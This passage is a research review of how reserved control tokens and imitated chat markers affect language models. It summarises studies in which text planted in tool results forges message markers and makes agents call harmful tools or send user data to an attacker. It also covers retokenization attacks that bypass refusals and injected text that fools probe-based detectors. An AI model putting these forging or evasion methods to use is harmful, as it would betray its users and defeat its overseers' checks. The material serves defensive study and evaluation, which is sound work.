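Si and colleagues describe the model's behaviour with an invalid string as a safe default inherited from Qwen3-8B, but their own results contradict this. On the English safety tests, the model scored 12.5 points higher than the original with a random string and 15.7 points higher with no system prompt. A tester who checked only for harm would have missed these changes because they are improvements. The version they released also has a mode for general use, in which 62% of responses to safety tests were safe, compared with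 71% for the original.

Benchmark averages can hide larger changes in a model's behavior. Adding refusals to Jain and colleagues' training data barely changed the average benchmark score but made false refusals far more common.

Some differences between models appear only after more training. Maini and colleagues found that, after safety fine-tuning, models with and without safety pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests. When they then trained the models on harmless mathematics problems, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose almost fourfold in the models with standard pretraining, but only slightly in those with safety pretraining. In a related test, a model that had learned the harmfulness tag only in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for a model that had learned it in pretraining.

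The tag may not explain the whole gap. The 8% matches the result for the full safety-pretrained model, which was also trained on rewritten web pages, refusals and moral lessons. Those materials alone had reduced the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Even so, the models differed in safety, although they had looked equally safe before the mathematics training.

Guo and colleagues compared their uncertainty marker with a second method, in which the model gives a confidence score after its answer. Both methods changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, but the marker considerably altered the model's internal representations in the later layers, while the confidence score left them almost unchanged. Measuring the weights therefore doesn't show how much a method changes the representations. They measured the representations where the signals appear, so the results don't show what happened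 on unrelated text.

A limited number of tests can miss rare side effects. Xhonneux and colleagues used 159 harmless prompts to check for false alarms. Even if a model passed all of them, its true false-alarm rate on similar prompts could be almost 2%, using the usual 95% upper limit of about 3/n for n tests without a failure. The result would not limit the possible rate on other kinds of prompt.

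Comparing the full probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on many kinds of text would be more sensitive, but it would still cover only the text tested. Ruling out changes on all other text would require freezing the weights used to process it.

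## Experiments that change the token while the text stays the same

The safety-signal experiments compared models with different training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the token. A more direct method keeps the model and the text fixed and changes only the token IDs. In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues did this with forged message markers, which can reach a model either as reserved tokens or in split encoding. The tokenizer runs on the defender's server, so defenders can control how an attacker's text is encoded. They can use the comparison to estimate how much of an attack they would stop by keeping reserved IDs out of untrusted text.

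### How the comparison works

The main test uses InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads a tool's response that contains an attacker's instruction. The instruction tells the agent to call a harmful tool in "direct harm" cases and to send the user's data to the attacker in "data stealing" cases. Zhan and colleagues ran 400 cases of each kind on each model. The attacker's text used the model's own markers to imitate a new message, and an attack counted as successful if the agent's next output called the attacker's tool.

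Splitting the markers removes the reserved IDs, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which could change the model's behaviour by themselves. A control version therefore kept the reserved IDs and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool response until the prompt had the same number of tokens. The main result is the difference between these two versions:

gap = success with reserved IDs (equal length) − success with split encoding

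A positive gap means that the reserved tokens make the attack stronger than the same characters in ordinary tokens.

Even without random sampling, between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed between identical runs, depending on the setting. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

### How much the reserved token adds

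The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points. The "plain labels" version uses ordinary words for the roles instead of the markers.

| Model | Attack | Plain labels | Split encoding | Reserved IDs, equal length | Reserved IDs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
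| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved tokens accounted for 39 to 66 points. The extra tokens hardly mattered, since the equal-length control stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, the split markers were even less effective than plain labels.

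The control split words about 25 tokens before the first marker, so it could have missed disruption at the marker. To check this, Zhan and colleagues split the words directly before the marker instead, which changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Splitting the words directly after the marker reduced the gap by more than 3 points only on Llama-3.1, where the gap remained above 40 points. Other samples of cases and a second program for running the models gave similar results.

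### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Qwen3-8B recognised the split markers from their spelling. The markers worked far better than plain labels, but capitalising the first letter of each one cut the success rate in direct-harm cases by 39 points. The same change made a difference of less than 10 points in the other models.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, success with split encoding fell from 75% to 36% in direct-harm cases, while success with reserved IDs rose slightly. The gap between the two grew from about 8 points to 50 in these cases, and from almost nothing to 26 points in data-stealing cases. For the larger Qwen3-32B, turning off reasoning widened the gap in direct-harm cases from 18 points to 35.

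The model apparently needs to reason before it treats the split text as the start of a new message, whereas the reserved token has this effect immediately. Reasoning helped the attacker in this case, since without it, splitting the markers raised the share of outputs with no tool call from 25% to 64%.

The gap also depends on what the forged message says. With two other forged messages, Qwen3-8B had gaps of about zero and 19 points, while Llama-3.1's gaps stayed between 55 and 62 points. Qwen3-8B's small gap in the main results therefore isn't fixed and can change with the message.

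### Why an earlier study found no effect

Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues had also split markers into one token per character on Qwen3-8B. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%, and they concluded that the attack relied on tag-like text rather than special tokens. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers the same way, the attack's success rate on that model fell by 54 percentage points.

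The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Zhan and colleagues also calculated the earlier measure, a probability, on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B it fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%, but a probability so close to 100% can change very little even when the underlying scores change a lot. The odds fell from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

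The measure also misses cases in which splitting the markers stops the model from calling any tool. In Zhan and colleagues' version, the prompt already contained the start of a tool call, and the calculation divided the probability only among the available tools, so the result shows only which tool the model would choose if it had to call one.

### The effect of a single vector

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a marker's input vector carries the effect by replacing the reserved tokens' vectors while keeping the tokens in place. They ran 510 direct-harm cases on two models.

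| Input vector at each marker | Success on Qwen3-8B | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Vector of another reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| Vector of the most similar ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Average vector of the marker's pieces | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Split encoding, for comparison | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On Llama-3.1, a single suitable vector was enough for the attack to work, and it could come from an ordinary token. The average of the marker's pieces was much less effective. The results on Qwen3-8B are less informative because the attack also worked well there with split markers, so the differences were small.

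Another reserved token's vector worked almost as well as the marker's own, although that token normally serves a different purpose. The models may therefore respond to something control tokens have in common, as well as to the specific marker. If so, a developer who gives a reserved token a new meaning may have to train away some authority it already has. Zhan and colleagues tested reserved tokens that were already in use, so an untrained placeholder might behave differently.

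### How instruction tuning strengthens the effect

To find out where this authority comes from, Zhan and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions. They measured how much the reserved tokens, compared with split encoding, raised the score of the attacker's tool relative to the user's. They did not use success rates, which would not be comparable because base models do not reliably end their turns.

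| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

An increase of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool, and an increase of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. Instruction tuning strengthened the effect of the reserved tokens in all three pairs. In two of those pairs, the reserved tokens had made the attacker's tool less likely before tuning.

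Zhan and colleagues suggest that the reserved markers' vectors come to signal the start of a new message because the markers appear only at real message boundaries during this training. This fits the gradient analysis, in which the model can rely on the token alone if no training example has a forged marker.

But the scores do not explain the size of the gaps in the main test. Seed-OSS-36B had a gap of 59 points in direct-harm cases but a score difference of only 0.33. The score test again forced the model to start a tool call, so it could not measure any effect on whether the model called a tool. Two of the three pairs also come from the same family.

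### Complete agent tasks and defensive prompts

InjecAgent checks only the agent's next tool call. AgentDojo, another benchmark, uses multi-step tasks and counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. On 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The gap varied widely by subject, and for Qwen3-8B it was 27 points in travel tasks and 2 in banking.

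The gaps are smaller partly because attacks succeed less often on AgentDojo to begin with. In a second set of tasks, splitting the markers reduced the attack success rate against Llama-3.1 in banking from 19.1% to 6.7%, a drop of about two thirds. Zhan and colleagues found positive gaps in all ten combinations of model and subject in this set, and six were significant in every run.

The system message also affects the results. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested five models on tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. The text contained a forged user message that told the model to output a certain phrase. One version of the system message only described the task, while the other also told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows how often the model produced the phrase.

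| Model | Task only, reserved IDs | Task only, ordinary tokens | With defensive sentence, reserved IDs | With defensive sentence, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100.0% | 67.2% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.0% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

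With the task-only prompt, the reserved IDs added 7.1 points on average. The same instruction without any markers already succeeded 62.4% of the time, and markers in ordinary tokens raised this to 92.8%, which left little room for improvement. With another injected instruction, the reserved IDs made almost no difference on average.

The defensive sentence made the difference visible in two models. It cut the success of the instruction without markers to 4.1% on Llama-3.1 and zero on Ministral, but a forged message with reserved IDs still succeeded almost every time. With the defensive sentence, the two Llama-3.1 results differ by 48 points, compared with 0.3 points in the task-only results. A test can therefore miss the effect of a reserved token if the model already obeys the attacker's text.

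Forged tool results depended more on the reserved IDs. On Qwen3.8-27B with the task-only prompt, forged results succeeded 66.2% of the time with reserved IDs and 14.5% without. Yang and colleagues did not control for the extra tokens, but Zhan and colleagues' results suggest these have little effect.

### What blocking reserved IDs can and cannot do

A defender can encode untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that no longer matches control tokens, so the same characters can no longer produce reserved IDs. Zhan and colleagues applied this to 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, and no token changed. When there was no attack, agents completed 69.0% of tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

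Blocking the IDs also helps with accidental collisions. Yang and colleagues gave models text that quoted their own control markers, as a log or a programming guide might, and asked them to copy the text, identify or count the markers, or redact them. With the usual tokenizer, the models were right 8.5% of the time, partly because writing a marker can end the model's message. With the IDs blocked, they were right 59.9% of the time. With filters that deleted or replaced the markers, they scored between 2.2% and 24.1%, because the filters changed the text the models had to work with.

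The tokenizer's splitting option often misses the markers around tool results, as it does in Qwen3. Zhan and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the markers it misses and found gaps of 9 to 20 points. Forged tool results had success rates 18 to 51 points lower than forged system messages.

Blocking the reserved IDs can also make attacks more successful. In Yang and colleagues' task-only tests, it raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, and the rate on Llama-3.1 from 25.7% to 90.9%. Blocking keeps the attacker's instruction inside the user's message, and some models apparently obey it more readily there than in a separate system message.

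The biggest limitation of blocking reserved IDs is that attackers can adapt. Blocking them greatly weakened the default attack on three of Zhan and colleagues' four main models. But when the attacker could try other text, the best success rate in direct-harm cases came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without the defence. On those same three models, the most successful text used ordinary tokens with vectors similar to those of the reserved ones, and a defender cannot block ordinary tokens without damaging legitimate text.

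This suggests another possible side effect of overloading. A developer who trains a model to respond to one token may also make it respond to ordinary tokens with similar vectors. Checking for the overloaded token's ID would not find this kind of collision, because the text would not contain that token. Zhan and colleagues tested deliberate attacks and did not measure how often this happens by accident.

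A model can also learn to tell instructions from data by their vectors. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a method that rotates the input vector of every token in untrusted data by a fixed amount. A reserved token in that data then no longer has the vector that the model treats as a command. When Yang and colleagues tested a model trained this way, none of their four attacks succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. However, its accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without the method.

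### How much unusual splitting changes by itself

A tokenizer can also split ordinary words into unusual tokens. This happens when a developer removes a token from its vocabulary, as Langlais and colleagues did with "catching". Studies of such retokenization show how much changing the tokens matters when no control token is involved.

Most instruction-tuned models still perform fairly well when the same text is split into different tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the text of 20 benchmarks into tokens at random. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. On some tasks, different splits improved performance. For example, grouping digits from the right raised Llama-3.1's accuracy in adding and subtracting large numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

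The performance loss depends on the language as well as the model. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* and found that, on average, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 23.7%. They left special tokens whole. Performance tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces.

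Models learn this tolerance gradually. Jain, Day and Can (2026, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Unusual splits caused differences in its early and middle layers that shrank but never disappeared. Its success on programming problems with unusual splits rose sharply during instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that this tolerance depended on separating the instruction from the answer. A small model they fine-tuned without a template could not write coherent answers to text split into single characters. Simple question and answer labels prevented this, so the separators did not have to be reserved tokens.

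Some token splits have much larger effects than the average. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split one token at a time in 20 sentences and measured the probability of a set continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about 10%, and 39% of splits raised it. The most harmful split made the continuation about 56 times less likely. By this measure, removing one token from the vocabulary should usually do little harm to a sentence that contains it, but it may sometimes do more.

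Safety behaviour was more fragile. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe replies to harmful requests that were tokenized normally. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, it gave unsafe replies in 22.8% of attempts. An attack that searched for splits that led to unsafe replies succeeded 40.0% of the time. These attacks require control over the token IDs, so someone who can only submit text to a model with a standard tokenizer cannot carry them out.

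The model's internal activity still carried much of the information about a request's topic. Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity to predict whether a request was harmful and what its topic was. Under attack, the harmfulness classifier's accuracy on harmful requests fell from 100% to 32%, much further than with random splits of similar length. The topic classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 59%, about the same as with random splits. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for refusal, unsafe replies to the successful attacks fell to 5%, so the model could still refuse, but the unusual tokens had failed to trigger the refusal.

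These results raise a possible objection to Zhan and colleagues' control, which also splits ordinary words, often including part of the attacker's instruction. If those splits made the model less cautious, they would raise the attack's success rate and exaggerate the gap. The effect cannot be large, because the control's success rate stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack's. The split markers themselves consist of the pieces the tokenizer would normally use for those characters.

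Fine-tuning can make a model respond more consistently when the same text is split into different tokens. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to respond to randomly split prompts as the original model responded to the same prompts tokenized normally. This cut the attack's success rate from 40.0% to about 2%, with some loss of benchmark accuracy. Training only on harmless prompts left the rate at 31.5%, so developers who want to protect refusals need to include harmful requests in the training data.

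The developer should also keep the answers in normal tokens. Wolf and colleagues proved that randomly splitting the answer raises the lowest loss the model can reach, because the model must also predict the splits, and that splitting only the prompt does not change this minimum. In their most extreme test of training on split answers, the model wrote unusual tokens at a rate of 42%, compared with less than 0.1% when they split only the prompts.

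## Tests of whether models accept imitated message markers

Keeping reserved IDs out of untrusted text stops an attacker from forging a real message marker, but the attacker can still write ordinary text that looks like one. In principle, a model could ignore every imitation, because the real markers show where each message begins and who sent it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that all of them often accepted imitations.

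### Rules that agree until someone cheats

An agent should obey its user and treat tool results as information, so it has to track who sent each message. It can do this reliably by finding the latest real marker and reading the role name after it. But other clues predict the sender almost as well in training, since users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data. A model could also rely on anything that looks like a marker, because training conversations rarely contain imitations.

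| How the model finds the sender | Ordinary conversation | Imitated style only | Imitated markers only | Both imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and meaning of the text | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Latest marker, real or imitated | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Latest real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can follow any of these rules. In their construction, a single number separates a model that trusts imitated markers from one that ignores them. The model gives each position j in the text a score and reads the role's name at the position with the highest one:

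score(j) = κj + β (n_j + r_j + η f_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token names a role (user or tool), r_j is 1 if a real marker comes just before it, and f_j is 1 if an imitation does. The κ term favours later positions, and β is large enough for markers to outweigh position. With η = 0 imitations have no effect, and with η = 1 they have the same effect as real markers. In a conversation without imitations, f_j is zero everywhere, so η doesn't affect the predictions and its gradient is zero. Training on such conversations therefore cannot correct η.

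Models do learn unreliable rules of this sort. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow the system message and treat the user's message as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the answers hardly changed. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, regardless of which message contained them. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its success rate against one set of attacks from 33% to 72%.

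After that fix, the model still used another shortcut, treating closeness to the start of the text as a sign of authority. When Wang and colleagues put a few general sentences before the main instruction in the system message, the model began to follow the user's text instead, and its accuracy on a simple password check fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers, so that the main instruction appeared further from the start, also made the model follow it less reliably.

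### The same request from a user and from a tool

A model may refuse a harmful request whoever sends it, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model recognised the sender. Edelman and colleagues therefore drew more than 100 random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's simulated office and tested each pair in two ways. In the control, the user asked for the first task and then for the attacker's task. In the injection test, the user asked only for the first task, and a tool result contained the attacker's task, written to look like a later message from the user. The ratio of the two success rates measures how far the model treated the imitation as a real request.

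| Model | Ratio | Success from a tool result | Success when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out less than a third of the attacker's tasks, but it did no more of them when the user asked, so the low rate is not evidence of resistance. Its ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

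Edelman and colleagues also built their own agent tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or forwarding an email. They drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool so that refusals would matter less. Every task ended in a specific tool call, so the researchers could tell whether the model had done the user's task or the attacker's. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4 and both Opus models, and in over 98% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded less often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, although that model had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo.

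These figures come from tests in which the attacker could put any text into a tool result and the software did not escape it, meaning that it did not replace characters such as line breaks and quotation marks with codes. The tokenizer still split the markers, so no reserved IDs reached the model. AgentDojo normally returns tool results in YAML, a structured text format that escapes such characters. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 fell to 86.6%, and the attack did not work on Opus 5. With JSON, another format, and the same characters escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping alone is therefore an unreliable defence, and its effectiveness depends on the format as well as the model.

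Neither set of results includes the same request without imitated markers. Some models might have obeyed a plain request in a tool result too, so the success rates don't show how much the markers contributed.

### Asking the model who sent a message

To separate the clues, Edelman and colleagues gave models a finished conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared the models' scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answers.

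In the test of misleading content, the researchers put the text of several real messages, from different senders, into one message. They added no imitated markers, so only the style and meaning of the text pointed to the wrong sender. In the test of misleading structure, they filled every message with random web text, which gave no hint of the sender, and surrounded part of it with imitated markers. They tried several styles of marker on each model and reported the most effective one.

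Different clues misled different models. Content rarely misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated structure did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitated structure. Few models seemed to rely on the real markers alone. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that both weaknesses exist than of how the models rank.

An attack that imitates both content and structure can work on models vulnerable to either one. Such attacks may also work on models with overloaded control tokens. If a token always appears next to the same words or formatting in the fine-tuning data, the model may learn to respond to those as well as to the token's ID.

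### Training against one kind of imitation

Many of the examples developers use to train models to resist prompt injections imitate what a user might write. To find out how this training affects a model's use of the other clue, Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial conversations. Users and tools each drew words at random from their own distribution. The assistant's words depended on who had sent the previous message, so the model had to identify the sender to predict them.

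Training had three stages, modelled on those of real language models:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all, and the other 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had markers made of special tokens.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations included messages with words from the wrong sender's distribution, while the correct response still depended on the true sender.

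After instruction tuning, the models ignored imitated markers, but misleading content fooled them. After adversarial training, they resisted misleading content but accepted imitated markers made of ordinary tokens. Attacks that combined the two remained effective. The models' attention patterns, which show the tokens a prediction draws on, shifted accordingly, from mostly nearby words to the latest role name that followed any marker, real or imitated.

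The artificial data leave out nearly everything else about language, and in pretraining these models had learned markers written in ordinary tokens. Real models probably have too, since web pages and code contain written-out chat templates, but this experiment can't measure how strong that effect is.

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with LoRA to answer questions about who sent a message. They trained one version on misleading content and another on imitated markers, and tested both on imitations held out from training.

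| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitated markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version learned to resist new examples of the kind it had trained on, but this resistance transferred little or not at all to the other kind. A developer who overloads a token as a message marker would therefore need training examples of both kinds, with the true sender as the correct answer. Even that may not be enough, because the test only measured whether the model could name the sender, and a model that can do so might still obey an imitated request during a task.

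### Why reserved tokens can still matter

Zhan and colleagues found that forged markers were far more effective with reserved tokens than with ordinary ones on three of four model families. Edelman and colleagues fooled nearly every commercial model using only ordinary tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Edelman and colleagues didn't compare the two encodings. We can't tell from their success rates how much reserved tokens would have helped, except that they couldn't have improved the attack on models it already fooled every time.

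The models differed too. Qwen3-8B, the exception in Zhan and colleagues' tests, often accepted split markers, much as the commercial models did. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also found that model families rely on different clues. It tested 14 open models with conflicting instructions, varying each instruction's position, role and label but not its text. Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later message, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models more often followed the developer's message.

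A model can respond more to a written label than to the real marker that should outrank it. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, Laddha and colleagues sent a policy either in the real system message or in a user message with a plain-text label. Every model they tested followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. These tests used open conflicts between instructions and did not try to disguise the sender.

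The attacks also differed. Zhan and colleagues' main test used one fixed text per model family that imitated a system message. Edelman and colleagues imitated a user's request and the conversation around it, so the style of the text fit the markers. Zhan and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which also avoided reserved IDs, had success rates between 70.4% and 92.2%, much closer to Edelman and colleagues' results.

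The two studies measured success differently. Zhan and colleagues counted how often the model called the attacker's tool, without checking whether it would do the same for a real user. In AgentDojo, Edelman and colleagues divided the attack's success rate by the rate at which the model carried out the same request from a real user. The attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded less than a third of the time, but measured by the ratio, it worked as well as a real request.

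Both findings can therefore be true, since some models depend heavily on the reserved token, but an attacker who imitates the other clues well can still succeed. To measure how much the token and the other clues each contribute, researchers could run both studies' attacks on the same open models, with and without reserved IDs, and compare the results with the same requests from a real user.

### Role confusion inside the model

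A model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of which sender it attributes text to, so researchers can also use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each token. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to score how strongly a model represents a token as part of a user's message. They hid a command in web pages and varied the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's score was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

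This strong link doesn't prove that the internal confusion causes the model to obey. Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated part of the study on one model with 16 harmful prompts and got results in the same direction. When Mogford then changed the internal signal directly, small changes had little effect on the attacks, and changes large enough to stop them worked no better than random ones of the same size. One of the paper's authors replied that the probes measure role confusion but may not find the signal that drives behaviour. The author argued that the web-page experiment still supports a causal role, because only the command's framing changed.

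Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a similar link with an adapted probe that measures how closely a model's internal representation of a text resembles that of a system message. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. On a Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On a Gemma model, the difference was smaller, at 0.80 and 0.76. A prompt with a low probe score may therefore still be an attack, but one that the model resisted.

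A probe that accurately predicts a model's behaviour can also be of little use for changing it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system message or the user when they conflicted. The best probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. In a smaller test, the model followed the system message 13% of the time without intervention. Pushing its internal activity in the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 16%, while using a direction averaged from four weaker probes raised it to 53%.

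### Detecting imitations from internal activity

A probe can help detect attacks even if it doesn't control behaviour. The software that runs a model can always identify which text came from a tool, so it can compare the true sender with the one the model seems to have assumed. Edelman and colleagues first asked the models directly who had sent the text. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of every injected tool result and none of the clean ones, which made the attacks easy to spot. But when the injected text also included instructions for answering such questions, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

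They then trained linear probes to tell tool results from other messages, using conversations made of random tokens. Because neither the words nor the length of a message revealed its sender, the probes had to rely on how the model represented the message's role. The detector scores each token in a tool result by how much it looks as if it came from another sender, then uses the highest score to decide whether to flag the result. This prevents an attacker from hiding an imitation in a long stretch of harmless text. In the test, the detector caught every attack that had defeated direct questions.

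In a wider test, the probes caught over 99% of the attacks on each model, with no false alarms on 2,156 harmless agent runs and conversations. By the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rate on similar data could still be about 0.14%. Even this may be optimistic, because the result uses the best threshold for the test data, which a developer would not know in advance. The test also left out attacks that had failed in all eight attempts against the model.

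The random training text may have helped keep the probes from learning incidental features of the conversation, which is a common problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes trained on examples of real injections in six open models. In the usual evaluation, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only text lengths and the position in the conversation. These probes flagged a median of 80% of conversations that matched an attack but had no injection, and 98% of harmless notices in the attack's format.

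Adding such cases to the training data reduced these false alarms to 17% and 11%. In applications that the training data didn't cover, false alarms were 6% and 10%, but the probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard version.

Edelman and colleagues' probes performed better than similar probes trained on injections, at least when the allowed false-alarm rate was 1% or less. However, they can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate another sender, and they require access to the model's internal activity. Kale and Vishwanath cite research showing that an attacker who knows about a probe can craft text that the probe classifies as harmless.

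Text that resembles a user's message by accident is a harder case for this method. A support log or programming guide may quote a conversation, and the model may represent part of it as a real user's message. The probe would correctly detect this confusion, but blocking the tool result would keep harmless information from the user. Edelman and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate for such text.

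## Reported failures in deployed software

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, but developers and users have also reported failures in deployed software, where ordinary text or a configuration file triggered a control meaning. These reports often identify the layer responsible, which may be the model, the tokenizer, the template or the serving software. They can't show how common the failures are, because nobody counts the conversations without failures, and people who get a strange reply rarely trace it to a token. They are also weak evidence about fine-tuning, since many of the failures would have happened whatever the model had learned.

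### Padding that hides the end of a reply

A chat model ends a reply with an end token, which signals the serving software to stop generating. The model has to learn when to write this token during fine-tuning, and a common shortcut can prevent that. Developers usually train on several examples at once and fill the shorter ones to the same length with a padding token. The model gains nothing from predicting padding, so the training software labels those positions −100, which excludes them from the loss.

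If a model has no padding token, developers often use its end token instead. This is also overloading, except that the token already had a control meaning. Han (2024) explains in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that this can go wrong because some software identifies padding by its ID and so also skips the real end token. The write-up of Han's talk gives the example of a one-token reply, 42, followed by the end token, 2, and two padding tokens.

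| Position | ID if padding shares the end token | Label | ID if padding has its own token | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| End of reply | 2 | −100 (skipped) | 2 | 2 |
| Padding | 2 | −100 (skipped) | 0 | −100 (skipped) |
| Padding | 2 | −100 (skipped) | 0 | −100 (skipped) |

With separate IDs, the loss for this example is

L = −log p(42) − log p(2 after 42)

When the end token shares its ID with another token, the loss term that rewards stopping disappears, so the end token is never the correct answer during training. Training still lowers its score a little at every other position. The model may then continue past the end of its answer until it reaches the length limit.

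*Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, from an older edition of the documentation for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library TRL, gives the same warning. It advises using different IDs for the padding and end tokens, because otherwise the model may not predict the end token properly.

A fine-tuned model can also fail to stop because the software never added an end token to its training examples. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn, a TRL maintainer, attributes some models' failure to stop to this cause, with the only end tokens in the sequence being padding. The proposed solution was a template that always adds an end token. That would not be enough if the loss still skipped every token with the padding ID, so a developer may need to fix both problems.

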